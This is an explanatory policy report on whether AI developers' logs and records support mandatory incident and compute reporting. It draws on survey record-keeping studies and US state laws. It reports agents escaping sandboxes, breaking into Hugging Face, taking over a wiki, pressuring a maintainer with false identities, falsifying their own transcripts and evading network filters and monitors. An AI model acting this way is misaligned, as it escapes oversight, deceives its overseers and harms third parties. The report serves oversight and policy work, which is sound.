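# What records AI developers keep, and whether mandatory reporting of incidents and training compute is feasible

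## What reporting rules need from a developer's records

Mandatory reporting laws require companies that build AI models to give a public authority certain facts, such as that a dangerous event has occurred or how much computing power was used to train a model. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws, which apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A company can report only what it knows, and for most of what regulators want, it needs a record, such as a log file, a timestamped alert or a bill for computer time. Whether a reporting rule works therefore depends partly on record-keeping practices, such as which logs a company stores and when it deletes them.

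### Training, agents and transcripts

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. In the first stage, the developer's computers work through an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next fragment, then software measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats until the predictions are good. Later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a scorer grades the attempts, and the parameters shift towards whatever earned the higher grade. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, points out that training takes a great deal of data and computing power, or "compute".

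Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on real numbers, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 FLOPs a second without a break for a hundred days, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25. Real chips run well below their theoretical speed, so getting a total from a record of chips and hours takes some calculation.

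An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. In its technical report on a July 2026 attack by its own agents, OpenAI describes giving agents a computer with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. The agents ran inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the company's other systems and the internet. Developers run agents during training, because reinforcement learning works by grading a model's attempts at tasks, and during evaluations, which test what a model can do. Dangerous behaviour can therefore come from a model that no customer has used. In May and June 2026 OpenAI began reinforcement-learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release, and one of them later drove most of the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

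An agent's transcript is the stored sequence of its inputs, outputs and tool calls, along with its written reasoning if the developer keeps it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used about 1,300 transcripts, each covering a single agent run, as a main source for its outside examination of the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Other records include logs of network traffic, lists of who used which password, and saved copies of the model from different points in training.

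### Incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions compromise the limits the operator uses to define the task or maintain human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

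In a control incident the AI system is the source, whereas in the older idea of a cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The definition also covers only "uninstructed" actions. If an attacker plants text that redirects the agent (prompt injection), the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. To classify an event, a developer must therefore be able to show what the agent read beforehand as well as what it did.

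Even with good records, whether an event counts as an incident or a near miss depends on the definition. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, counts this as a near miss. That fits the approach of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for what could plausibly lead to harm. Under the American wording, the case looks more like a completed incident, since the agent had already acted well outside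 its task. The two approaches also require different evidence. Harm appears in the victim's records, but the developer's records can show that an agent exceeded its limits only if someone wrote those limits down.

### Event reports and compute reports

A developer files an event report after an incident. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The company has a set period to send the notification, and information flows only from industry to government.

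Governments want such reports because no safety policy prevents every bad outcome. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a reporting system would let officials monitor the effects of models in use and see where existing legal powers fall short. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that an American company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule. After OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

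Developers file compute reports, by contrast, when a model's training compute passes a threshold. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, and developers can estimate it before anyone has tested the finished model, so the report gives officials early notice that a powerful system exists or is on the way. Laws often use the same measure to define which companies they cover. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to keep the ability to change both the metric and the value. Where one threshold applies to both compute and incident reporting, a company whose compute is undercounted could be exempt from incident reporting altogether.

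Incident and training-compute reports are both made up of data items, the individual pieces of information that a form requires. For incidents, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes items on the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, the people and organisations affected, the technical details and the surrounding circumstances. Some of these items will be easy for a developer to supply and others nearly impossible, so it makes more sense to assess the feasibility of each item than of incident reporting as a whole.

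### Five questions about each data item

Feasibility comes down to five questions, and a data item can pass some of them and fail others.

1. Does the record exist? If nobody switched a log on, the information may be gone for good. Running the agent again is a poor substitute, because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, a difficulty that ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the May workshop.

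2. Does it match the rule's definition? A network log lists connections and has no column for "uninstructed". A cloud bill lists chip-hours where the rule calls for FLOP. Somebody has to translate, and the translation involves judgement.

3. Can the developer retrieve it before the deadline? Deletion schedules matter here, and so does search. METR first visited OpenAI at the end of July, and received a more comprehensive set of transcripts only on its third visit, in mid-August, about five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began. METR wanted far more than a form would require. Still, the delay lends some support to the Frontier Model Forum's warning against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, even though the Forum's members would be the ones filing.

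4. What does retrieval cost? METR's investigation took three people six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly because the transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading. A single date or total should cost a tiny fraction of that, unless finding it means searching the same pile.

5. Can anyone else check it? A company may have reasons to shade an answer, and its logs can also be wrong without its knowledge. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, by making one command appear in place of another. The agencies' October practices accordingly recommend time-stamped logs that resist tampering.

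### A worked example: the date of discovery

The "date the incident was discovered" can be unclear. For example, an automated monitor might flag an agent's behaviour on 4 May, but the alert might sit in a queue until an analyst opens it on 6 July.

The developer probably has a record of when the monitoring software raised the alert and another of when the analyst first looked at it, though neither is labeled "discovery". The second record exists if the software logs who opened what, or if the analyst started a case file.

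The discovery date depends on how the rule defines discovery. If a company discovers an event when its systems first register it, the date is 4 May. If a person must become aware of the event, the date is 6 July. It could be later still if the rule means the day on which someone with authority concluded that the event met the legal test. If the rule allows fifteen days, the report would be due on 19 May under the first definition, and the company would miss that deadline before anyone had looked at the event. Under the second definition, the report would be due on 21 July.

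Whether the company can retrieve the records in time depends on which ones still exist after those 63 days. The alert may still be there while the transcript it points to is gone, in which case the company could give the date of its discovery but not say what it discovered. One person can look up the timestamp in a few minutes, but a team could need several days to establish that no earlier alert concerned the same agent or its near-identical copies running in parallel.

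The hardest part is checking when the developer noticed an incident. A victim's logs can show when an agent broke in, but only the developer has evidence of when it noticed, and it has a motive to prefer a later date.

A gap of two months is plausible. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security company's co-founder, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days.

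OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack shows that a single case can produce several candidate dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found an intruder's access rights in an internal software store. OpenAI detected more suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

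The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, so only the last two dates are plausible for that event. But if the incident is the agents' escape from their limits, staff had seen an instance about eight weeks earlier. OpenAI adds that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Because one part of the company had information that another part lacked, a rule based on what "the developer" knew would have to specify whose knowledge counts.

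Faster monitoring removes most of the ambiguity about when a developer discovered an incident. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The time of discovery differs by only three minutes depending on whether a rule counts the alert or the acknowledgement.

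### What outsiders can know about the records

Most public evidence about developers' records comes from the developers themselves, and much of it appeared only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI published its sequence of alerts because its agents had broken into another company, and it chose what to include both there and in its account of later improvements. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the attack through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The test shows that a substantial record of the attack survived, but it is weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform on an unfamiliar event, because OpenAI already understood the attack.

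Outside investigation helps, but the company largely sets its limits. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and could redact any non-public information, though METR says that no important redaction went unmentioned. METR also admits that it tried to write its report in a way that would not discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process, and METR did not verify the company's report, so its work does not independently confirm when OpenAI made each discovery. OpenAI says that it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

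Sometimes the evidence is in records that the developer does not control. Researchers used the site's edit history to reconstruct the German wiki episode, which involved roughly 17,000 posts, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). An edit history can show when the posts were made, but not when the company noticed them.

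The published cases are also a small and unrepresentative part of what the companies have on file. TechRadar's author counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the likely number above 80. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of events. That figure comes from unnamed sources and includes both failed and successful attempts. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) notes that most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. The counts use different units, so a ratio between them would be meaningless.

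Government documents mostly cover what records companies ought to keep, so they give little information about what developers actually keep. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change for AI incidents. Statistical agencies have a more direct way to find out what records organisations hold, called a record-keeping study. Before a survey begins, they ask the organisations that will have to answer it what their records contain, in what units, and how much effort it would take to provide the information. Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI developers.

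## How record-keeping studies are done before a mandatory survey

The US Census Bureau interviewed 58 companies about their bookkeeping in 2019 and 2021, while it was redesigning its annual business surveys. It had been running separate surveys for different sectors, so a company that manufactured goods, sold them wholesale and also owned shops could receive three forms, each covering revenue, expenses and inventory for a different part of the business. A panel of the National Academies of Sciences had recommended a single system to reduce respondents' work and improve the data. Diane Willimack and her colleagues wanted to know what companies' records contained before anyone wrote the combined questionnaire.

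### Whom the Bureau interviewed, and how

*Odyssey Respondent Research Record Keeping Study* (Willimack, Marquette and Hanna, 2020) describes a first round of 28 interviews with "medium size" companies, held from August to November 2019 in four cities in the Northeast and the South. Every company was already sampled for at least two of the existing surveys, and nearly all worked in two or more sectors. Thirteen had more than 50 establishments (individual business locations), and 17 operated in more than five states.

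The Bureau picked medium-sized companies because it expected them to have trouble. These firms organise their reporting in many different ways, and they had the lowest response rate in the 2017 Economic Census, according to *Expanding Record-Keeping Study Methodology to Assess Structure and Availability of Data* (Cidade, Willimack and colleagues, 2021). A sample like this is good for discovering what can go wrong, but much less useful for estimating how often it does across all businesses.

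The draft of the Census Bureau's *Record Keeping Study Interview Guide* (2019) allows an hour and a half to two hours for each interview. It groups the research questions under four headings:

- Definition: what does the company mean by a data item, and what does it include or leave out?
- Unit: at what level do the figures exist (the whole company, one location, a state, an industry)?
- Timing: when are the figures ready, and do some arrive later than others?
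- Burden: how much reworking do the figures need, how many people have to help, and how long does it take?

These headings cover most of what decides whether an AI developer could fill in a report, but not whether anyone else could check its answers. That omission matters more when a company reports its own failures than when it counts inventory.

Interviewers first asked about each respondent's job and the colleagues who supplied figures for government surveys, then presented a mock chart of accounts. A chart of accounts is an index of all the accounts in a company's general ledger, with categories such as sales, payroll and equipment. Respondents compared the mock chart with their company's own, and explained where the underlying data sat and which software held it. Most people would struggle to describe their record-keeping without a prompt, and Cidade and colleagues found that the mock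 chart helped respondents understand the task and explain how their own books differed.

Interviewers next connected the company's books to actual survey questions on five topics: business segments by industry, sales, inventory, expenses (including payroll) and capital expenditure. For each topic, the respondent showed the interviewer how they got from the chart of accounts to the answer. Where the records didn't match the question, the interviewer asked why and how the respondent worked around it. Interviewers also planned to bring the company's past answers to these surveys, so that they could discuss real figures.

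### What the companies could supply

All the companies in the first round had a recognisable chart of accounts, and the charts differed mainly in the detail. The Bureau's industry categories caused problems. American statistical agencies classify businesses with a nested code, in which 31 means manufacturing, 3111 and 3119 are branches of food manufacturing, and 311111 is dog and cat food. At least seven of the 28 companies may have been in the wrong class or may not have understood the distinctions between classes. Different forms used different levels of the code, which added to the difficulty.

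The companies did not use the word "establishment" either. They had regions, offices, cost centres and departments. Some could not easily attribute revenue to individual locations, while others could because managers used location figures to make decisions or set budgets. Almost all of them broke down their products in ways that did not match the Bureau's categories.

Timing was less of a problem. Seventeen companies had financial years that roughly followed the calendar year, and almost all said June was a good month to respond. They also wanted a calendar showing which forms were coming and when each was due.

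Nearly every respondent had to ask colleagues for information. The surveys did not match companies' existing management, financial or regulatory reports, so somebody had to rework the numbers, and respondents disliked having to decide how. An AI developer would face the same kind of decision, with greater consequences, when judging whether activity in a network log counts as an "uninstructed" action.

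In the winter of 2021 the researchers interviewed 30 more companies, remotely because of the pandemic, and tried to measure how accessible the data were. In an on-screen card sort, respondents saw six levels at which a company might report a figure and dragged each one into a coloured box while thinking aloud. Respondents took green to mean a figure they could pull from an existing report. Yellow generally meant changing a report or running a new one. Orange meant involving other people or systems, and red meant that the company did not track the information or could not get at it.

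Cidade and colleagues give these counts for total revenue in 2019, out of 30 companies:

| Colour chosen | Whole company | Establishment | Line of business | State | General industry (4-digit code) | Specific industry (6-digit code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 29 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Orange | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
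| None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

The last row covers cases where the respondent could not comment on the topic, the concept did not apply, or the interviewer doubted that the respondent had understood the task.

Very few companies chose red. They nearly always had revenue data of some kind, and the effort of reporting it depended on how the Bureau wanted it divided. Almost all could easily report total company revenue, but only six could easily report revenue for a specific industry. Payroll was harder still. Ten companies could easily report it by establishment, three by general industry and two by specific industry. Companies found it easier to report data by the divisions they used themselves than by those the Bureau had created.

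This finding has the clearest bearing on AI reporting. A developer might know exactly how much it spent on chips last quarter and still need a lot of work to determine how much of that went into one model. Asking whether developers have "compute records" would not reveal this problem.

### What changed as a result

The team made some of the changes during the research. They had expected "line of business" to mean roughly the same as "industry". After the first few interviews of the second round, they saw that the terms differed and began asking about them separately.

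After the first round, Willimack and colleagues recommended a larger change to the survey's proposed structure, replacing forms for each industry with questions for each topic. A company would report its total revenue first and then divide it among manufacturing, wholesale and retail. It would do the same for expenses and inventory, in the order of an ordinary income statement or balance sheet. The company would still have to split its figures, but it would start with a number it could find and see the whole business at once.

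The 2020 proposal was only a proof of concept. Its outline of the new form has a question mark beside plant-level figures for manufacturers, and the researchers had not decided whether to ask for breakdowns by location, business segment or cost centre. Evidence from the card sort a year later favoured locations over industry codes, although only half the companies could easily supply revenue even by location.

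### Why testing the questions is not enough

People answering a household survey can usually rely on memory, but someone answering for a business has to get the information from the organisation. Bavdaž, Giesen and colleagues, in *Qualitative Testing for Official Establishment Survey Questionnaires*, describe answering a business survey as a two-level process. Individuals read and think about the questions, while the organisation assigns the work, provides the information and authorises the answer. One employee may coordinate the response, another may hold the data, and a third may have to approve the response before it is sent.

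A company may therefore struggle to answer a question for several reasons. It may never have recorded the event. It may have a record that the person filling in the form cannot open or does not know about, just as OpenAI's leaders of incident response did not know about the agents' message board. Or the record may measure something slightly different, so the person has to calculate or estimate the answer.

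Agencies normally test a draft form with cognitive interviews, in which a researcher asks people how they understand each question and arrive at an answer. Snijkers, Arentsen and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Response Process in Large Businesses*, a Lisbon workshop paper, that these interviews mainly test comprehension, the first step in the standard model of how people answer survey questions. Snijkers hypothesizes that the next step, retrieval, matters more when reporting is complex. If so, an agency that waits for a draft questionnaire before talking to businesses has waited too long, because it has already settled most of what it will ask for.

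The paper draws on a Dutch attempt to merge two surveys of large companies. Statistics Netherlands and the Dutch central bank each collected financial data, and their results should have roughly agreed but did not. In 2014 their experts listed in detail the figures that a new quarterly survey would require from the country's 360 largest non-financial enterprises. Before writing the questionnaire, Statistics Netherlands checked whether companies could supply these figures.

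In April and May 2015, researchers visited five enterprise groups and spent about two hours with each, going through the items line by line. The accounting firm PwC did its own study, using desk research and visits to four enterprises. The two teams shared no information while they worked, to avoid influencing each other.

The researchers then colour-coded the items on the list. Green items were in the group accounts, yellow items were held centrally but outside those accounts (for example, in the treasury department), orange items were scattered among local ledgers, and red items did not exist. The colours showed managers where errors and blank answers were likely, since the risk grows with the number of people and sources a company has to consult. The Census Bureau later adapted this scale for its card sort.

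Both teams concluded that merging the surveys made sense for the two agencies but offered the companies no benefit, so it might not improve the data or reduce the work. The agencies went ahead, but they dropped some items, built an online form that several people in different places could fill in, and planned a pilot year to give companies time to prepare. They had hoped to start in the first quarter of 2017, but by the time of the Lisbon workshop the start date had moved to early 2019.

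Later tests confirmed the concern about retrieval. Companies navigated the draft form without much trouble in 2016, and usability tests in 2017 also went well. But on a last round of visits in mid-2018, researchers found that accountants could easily use the questionnaire and still had difficulty getting the data for it. In response, Statistics Netherlands drew up a preparation plan in which each company would identify everyone who had worked on the old reports, agree with them on a single process, and put it in place.

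The Dutch case shows that a form can pass its usability tests and still be hard to complete. It does not show how common this problem is, because the two teams made only nine visits in total in 2015, all to very large companies. But large companies with complicated internal structures are a reasonable comparison for the biggest AI developers.

### A warning from household receipts

Record-keeping interviews usually rely on what people say about their files. *Availability of Respondent Provided Financial Records to Supplement Self-Reports of Household Expenditures* (Geisen, Lau and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which researchers asked to see the records themselves.

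The study was a trial for the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. Between February and May 2011, interviewers visited 115 people around Raleigh-Durham and Washington, D.C. In the first interview, people reported what their households had spent over the past three months on categories such as housing, utilities, furniture and clothing. The interviewer returned four to seven days later, and the respondent had to produce a receipt, bill, bank statement or similar record for each expense. Respondents received $40 for the first interview and $60 for the second.

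They found records for 1,082 of 3,039 expenditures, or 36%. Almost everyone (106 people) found at least one. The gaps followed a pattern:

- People had records for 46% of purchases from the current or previous month, and 38% of those from two or three months back.
- For appliances, a category that includes toasters and coffee machines, the figure was 24%. For phone and internet bills it was 38%.
- Respondents said that they did not keep records for cheap items or for things they did not plan to return.
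- They could often look up recurring bills online or in their email, even if they had made no effort to save them.

Answers given without a record were not very reliable. Only 30% of the reported costs matched the records exactly, and the typical report was off by about 30%. As many people guessed too high as too low.

The 36% figure does not apply to companies. It comes from a convenience sample of households, which have no accounts department or auditor. Most firms clearly keep better financial records than most families do. In the Census Bureau's card sort, 29 of 30 companies said they could easily report their total revenue.

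The reasons behind the figure may still apply to AI developers. People had records when they expected to need them, or when somebody else was keeping them anyway. A developer's cloud bill is like a phone bill because it arrives regularly and the supplier has a copy. A near miss that nobody intends to follow up is more like the toaster. This analogy isn't evidence about AI companies, but it gives a reason to expect that records of compute will be easier to find than records of minor incidents.

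The household study also omits purchases that people forgot, since its 3,039 expenditures are only the ones they reported. People probably had fewer receipts for the forgotten purchases. Similarly, researchers who ask a developer for the records of its known incidents will learn nothing about the incidents it failed to notice, which are likely to be the worst documented.

Asking people in advance to save their receipts would probably produce more records, but Geisen and colleagues warn that it could also change what people buy, since someone who tracks every purchase may spend less. That would distort a survey of household spending. Regulators might welcome a similar change in behavior among AI developers, provided that companies responded by taking fewer risks rather than by writing less down.

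### What the method cannot establish

Bavdaž and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that exploratory interview studies have about 15 participants, give or take ten. Researchers usually choose participants to cover as many kinds of business as possible, and stop when new interviews turn up no new problems. This finds problems efficiently, but the results do not generalise to all businesses, so the card sort's 15 green answers out of 30 cannot be used to estimate the share of American companies that can easily report revenue by location. Nineteen of those 30 companies had no more than 30 establishments, so the result may overstate how easily larger firms can report it on average.

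Willingness to take part also biases the results, because a company with tidy records has less to fear from an interview about them. Bavdaž and colleagues recommend comparing the companies that researchers approached with the ones that agreed, and considering what the refusals might reveal. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one refusal could leave a study without data on a large part of the industry.

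Companies also do not always do what they say they do. In the card sort, respondents judged how hard it would be to get a figure, but nobody tested this by getting it. The Dutch researchers say they did not have time to check whether each item was available in the records. Bavdaž and colleagues say people often cannot foresee the problems with a question until they start answering it, so they advise researchers to visit the workplace and watch respondents fill in the real form. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to ask for the transcript of a specific agent run from three months ago. Receiving it would be stronger evidence than a written policy that the company keeps transcripts for three months.

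Findings about records also go out of date. In the Netherlands, nearly four years separated the first visits from the planned start of the survey. One company in the Census Bureau's second round found that most of the industry codes on file for it described businesses it had dissolved more than four years earlier. A new survey can also change the records that researchers studied. Snijkers and colleagues expected the burden on Dutch companies to rise at first, then fall after a year or two, once the companies had set up a reporting process. AI developers may change their systems faster. OpenAI expanded its monitoring within months of the attack on Hugging Face, so what interviews in June 2026 found about its monitoring would already be out of date.

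There is fairly little evidence that these studies improve the eventual data. Bavdaž and colleagues acknowledge that few quantitative assessments exist of what qualitative testing achieves, and that their recommendations rest partly on their own judgement. The method is useful mainly because it catches obvious mismatches with little effort. Five two-hour visits take far less work than a quarterly survey of 360 companies that cannot answer it.

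### The nearest equivalent for AI

The closest thing to a record-keeping study in the AI industry concerns buildings and electricity. In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, used emergency authority to start a survey of cryptocurrency mining operations, which run their own type of data centre. It halted the survey after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. The agency has moved more slowly on data centres in general.

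On 25 March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies of data centre energy use. It planned web surveys in Texas and Washington state, and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. It had identified 196 companies with data centres in these areas and would ask each to report on the energy use of at least one data centre.

In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren two weeks later, EIA (2026) called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey. The pilots covered electricity consumption, on-site generation, cooling, the age and size of buildings, and measures of the servers. To limit the work, the agency would send each company only some of the questions, depending on where its data centre was. It wanted the first responses by May, and planned a second set of pilots with an improved questionnaire in at least three more states. It expected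 to finish both sets by the end of September.

The agency said it wanted to find out which questions would yield good data, which is also the purpose of a record-keeping study. But a web survey reveals less than an interview about a company's records. If a company leaves the question about server use blank, it may not have the figure, may not have wanted to look for it, or may prefer to keep it private. The in-person interviews could reveal which reason applies, if the interviewers asked.

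On 27 November 2026 the agency moved on to the national survey, proposing an annual form, EIA-872, for every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the notice estimates 1,400 respondents and about 8.7 hours of work per response, but does not list the questions or specify whether answering would be compulsory. The comment period runs until 26 January 2027. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the 8.7-hour estimate reflects what companies experienced.

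The agency has at least dealt with the unit problem that troubled the Census Bureau's respondents. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), the agency's definition of a data centre covers separate buildings and clearly marked parts of buildings, along with their power and cooling equipment, and campuses where several buildings share those systems.

Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, reported in June that fewer than a third of companies had answered a state agency's survey. By December, 95% of projects had responded to an audit of water and energy use ordered by the governor, even though it had more than 250 questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The comparison is rough because the first figure counts companies and the second counts projects,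 but it suggests that many of the companies that ignored the earlier survey could have answered at least some of it. The higher response rate does not show how good the answers were, or whether they came from meters or guesses.

The Texas operators were much less willing to make their answers public. The state's grid operator asked for permission to publish individual responses, and by early December only six of more than 400 projects had said they were open to it. A grid official thought this was partly because operators worried about revealing exact locations. The federal survey would publish only aggregate figures, under a law that protects the confidentiality of statistical responses.

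Electricity use is also one of the easier things to ask about, because data centres have meters and receive bills, and both the operator and the utility have reasons to keep accurate records. The operator may know much less about what the electricity was used for. If it rents space to several customers, it can report the building's consumption to the kilowatt-hour without knowing whether any of them trained an AI model there.

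## What incident-reporting rules ask developers to report

The laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. A report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was connected with the company's internal use of a model. Filling in the report should not take long. Deciding whether an event is reportable is harder, because the laws define reportable events by injuries, deception and risk, which software does not log directly.

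### Which events count in the American states

California's law came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the parameters set in training), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
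- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder, extortion or theft; or evading the control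 of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the first category does not require a report. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" differently in its whistleblower provisions, where the term also covers a theft of weights that damages only property. An employee's job may therefore include handling "critical safety incidents" that the company has no duty to report.

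New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315 covers much the same four categories, according to Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

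The compute threshold further limits which incidents developers must report. SB 53 requires reports about frontier models but only encourages them about other general-purpose models, so an agent running on a smaller research model could cause serious damage without the developer having to report it. A model's training compute includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model, so the developer may need the earlier model's compute records to work out whether a research model exceeds the threshold.

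### When the clock starts

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law does not define discovery. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but they define more specifically when the period begins. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it begins in New York when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. Greenberg Traurig describes a similar test in Illinois, so a developer may have to report an incident before it finishes investigating.

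In the earlier example, monitoring software raised an alert on 4 May and an analyst opened it on 6 July. Under this wording, the alert alone probably would not start New York's reporting period, since no person had yet learned anything from it. If the analyst first had enough evidence for a reasonable belief at noon on 8 July, the report would be due at noon on 11 July. The California report would be due on 21 July if discovery means opening the alert, or 23 July if it means forming that belief.

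To show that it met the deadline, a company needs a record of what its staff knew and when. The National Law Review's guide advises companies to write down when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they decided whether to report it. But the four items that the states require include the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it, so an official could not tell from those items alone whether a report was late.

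New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the office can make rules. By late November the office appeared to have issued guidance and opened an online portal, but not to have issued a formal implementing regulation. Under the guidance, a developer may amend its report as it learns more. Large developers are also to file separate summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

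Illinois's starting date is less clear. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the core requirements, including incident reports, start on 1 January 2028. Both could be right if the Act takes effect a year before those requirements do.

### How little a report must contain

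Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* show that the four required items are almost identical in the three states. They do not include the model's name or version, the number of people harmed, the cause, or the evidence the company holds. The state offices could add fields, because the laws list only what the reporting mechanism must include. California has a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially, but the page introducing it, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, does not list the questions.

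A short form makes a short deadline more realistic. No company could do an analysis like METR's in 72 hours, but it could write a "short and plain statement." However, the state may learn little beyond the fact that something happened. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but does not have to. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports but does not expressly allow it to demand the transcripts behind them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that California will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

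The public will learn even less, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. New York's office will also publish an annual summary, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

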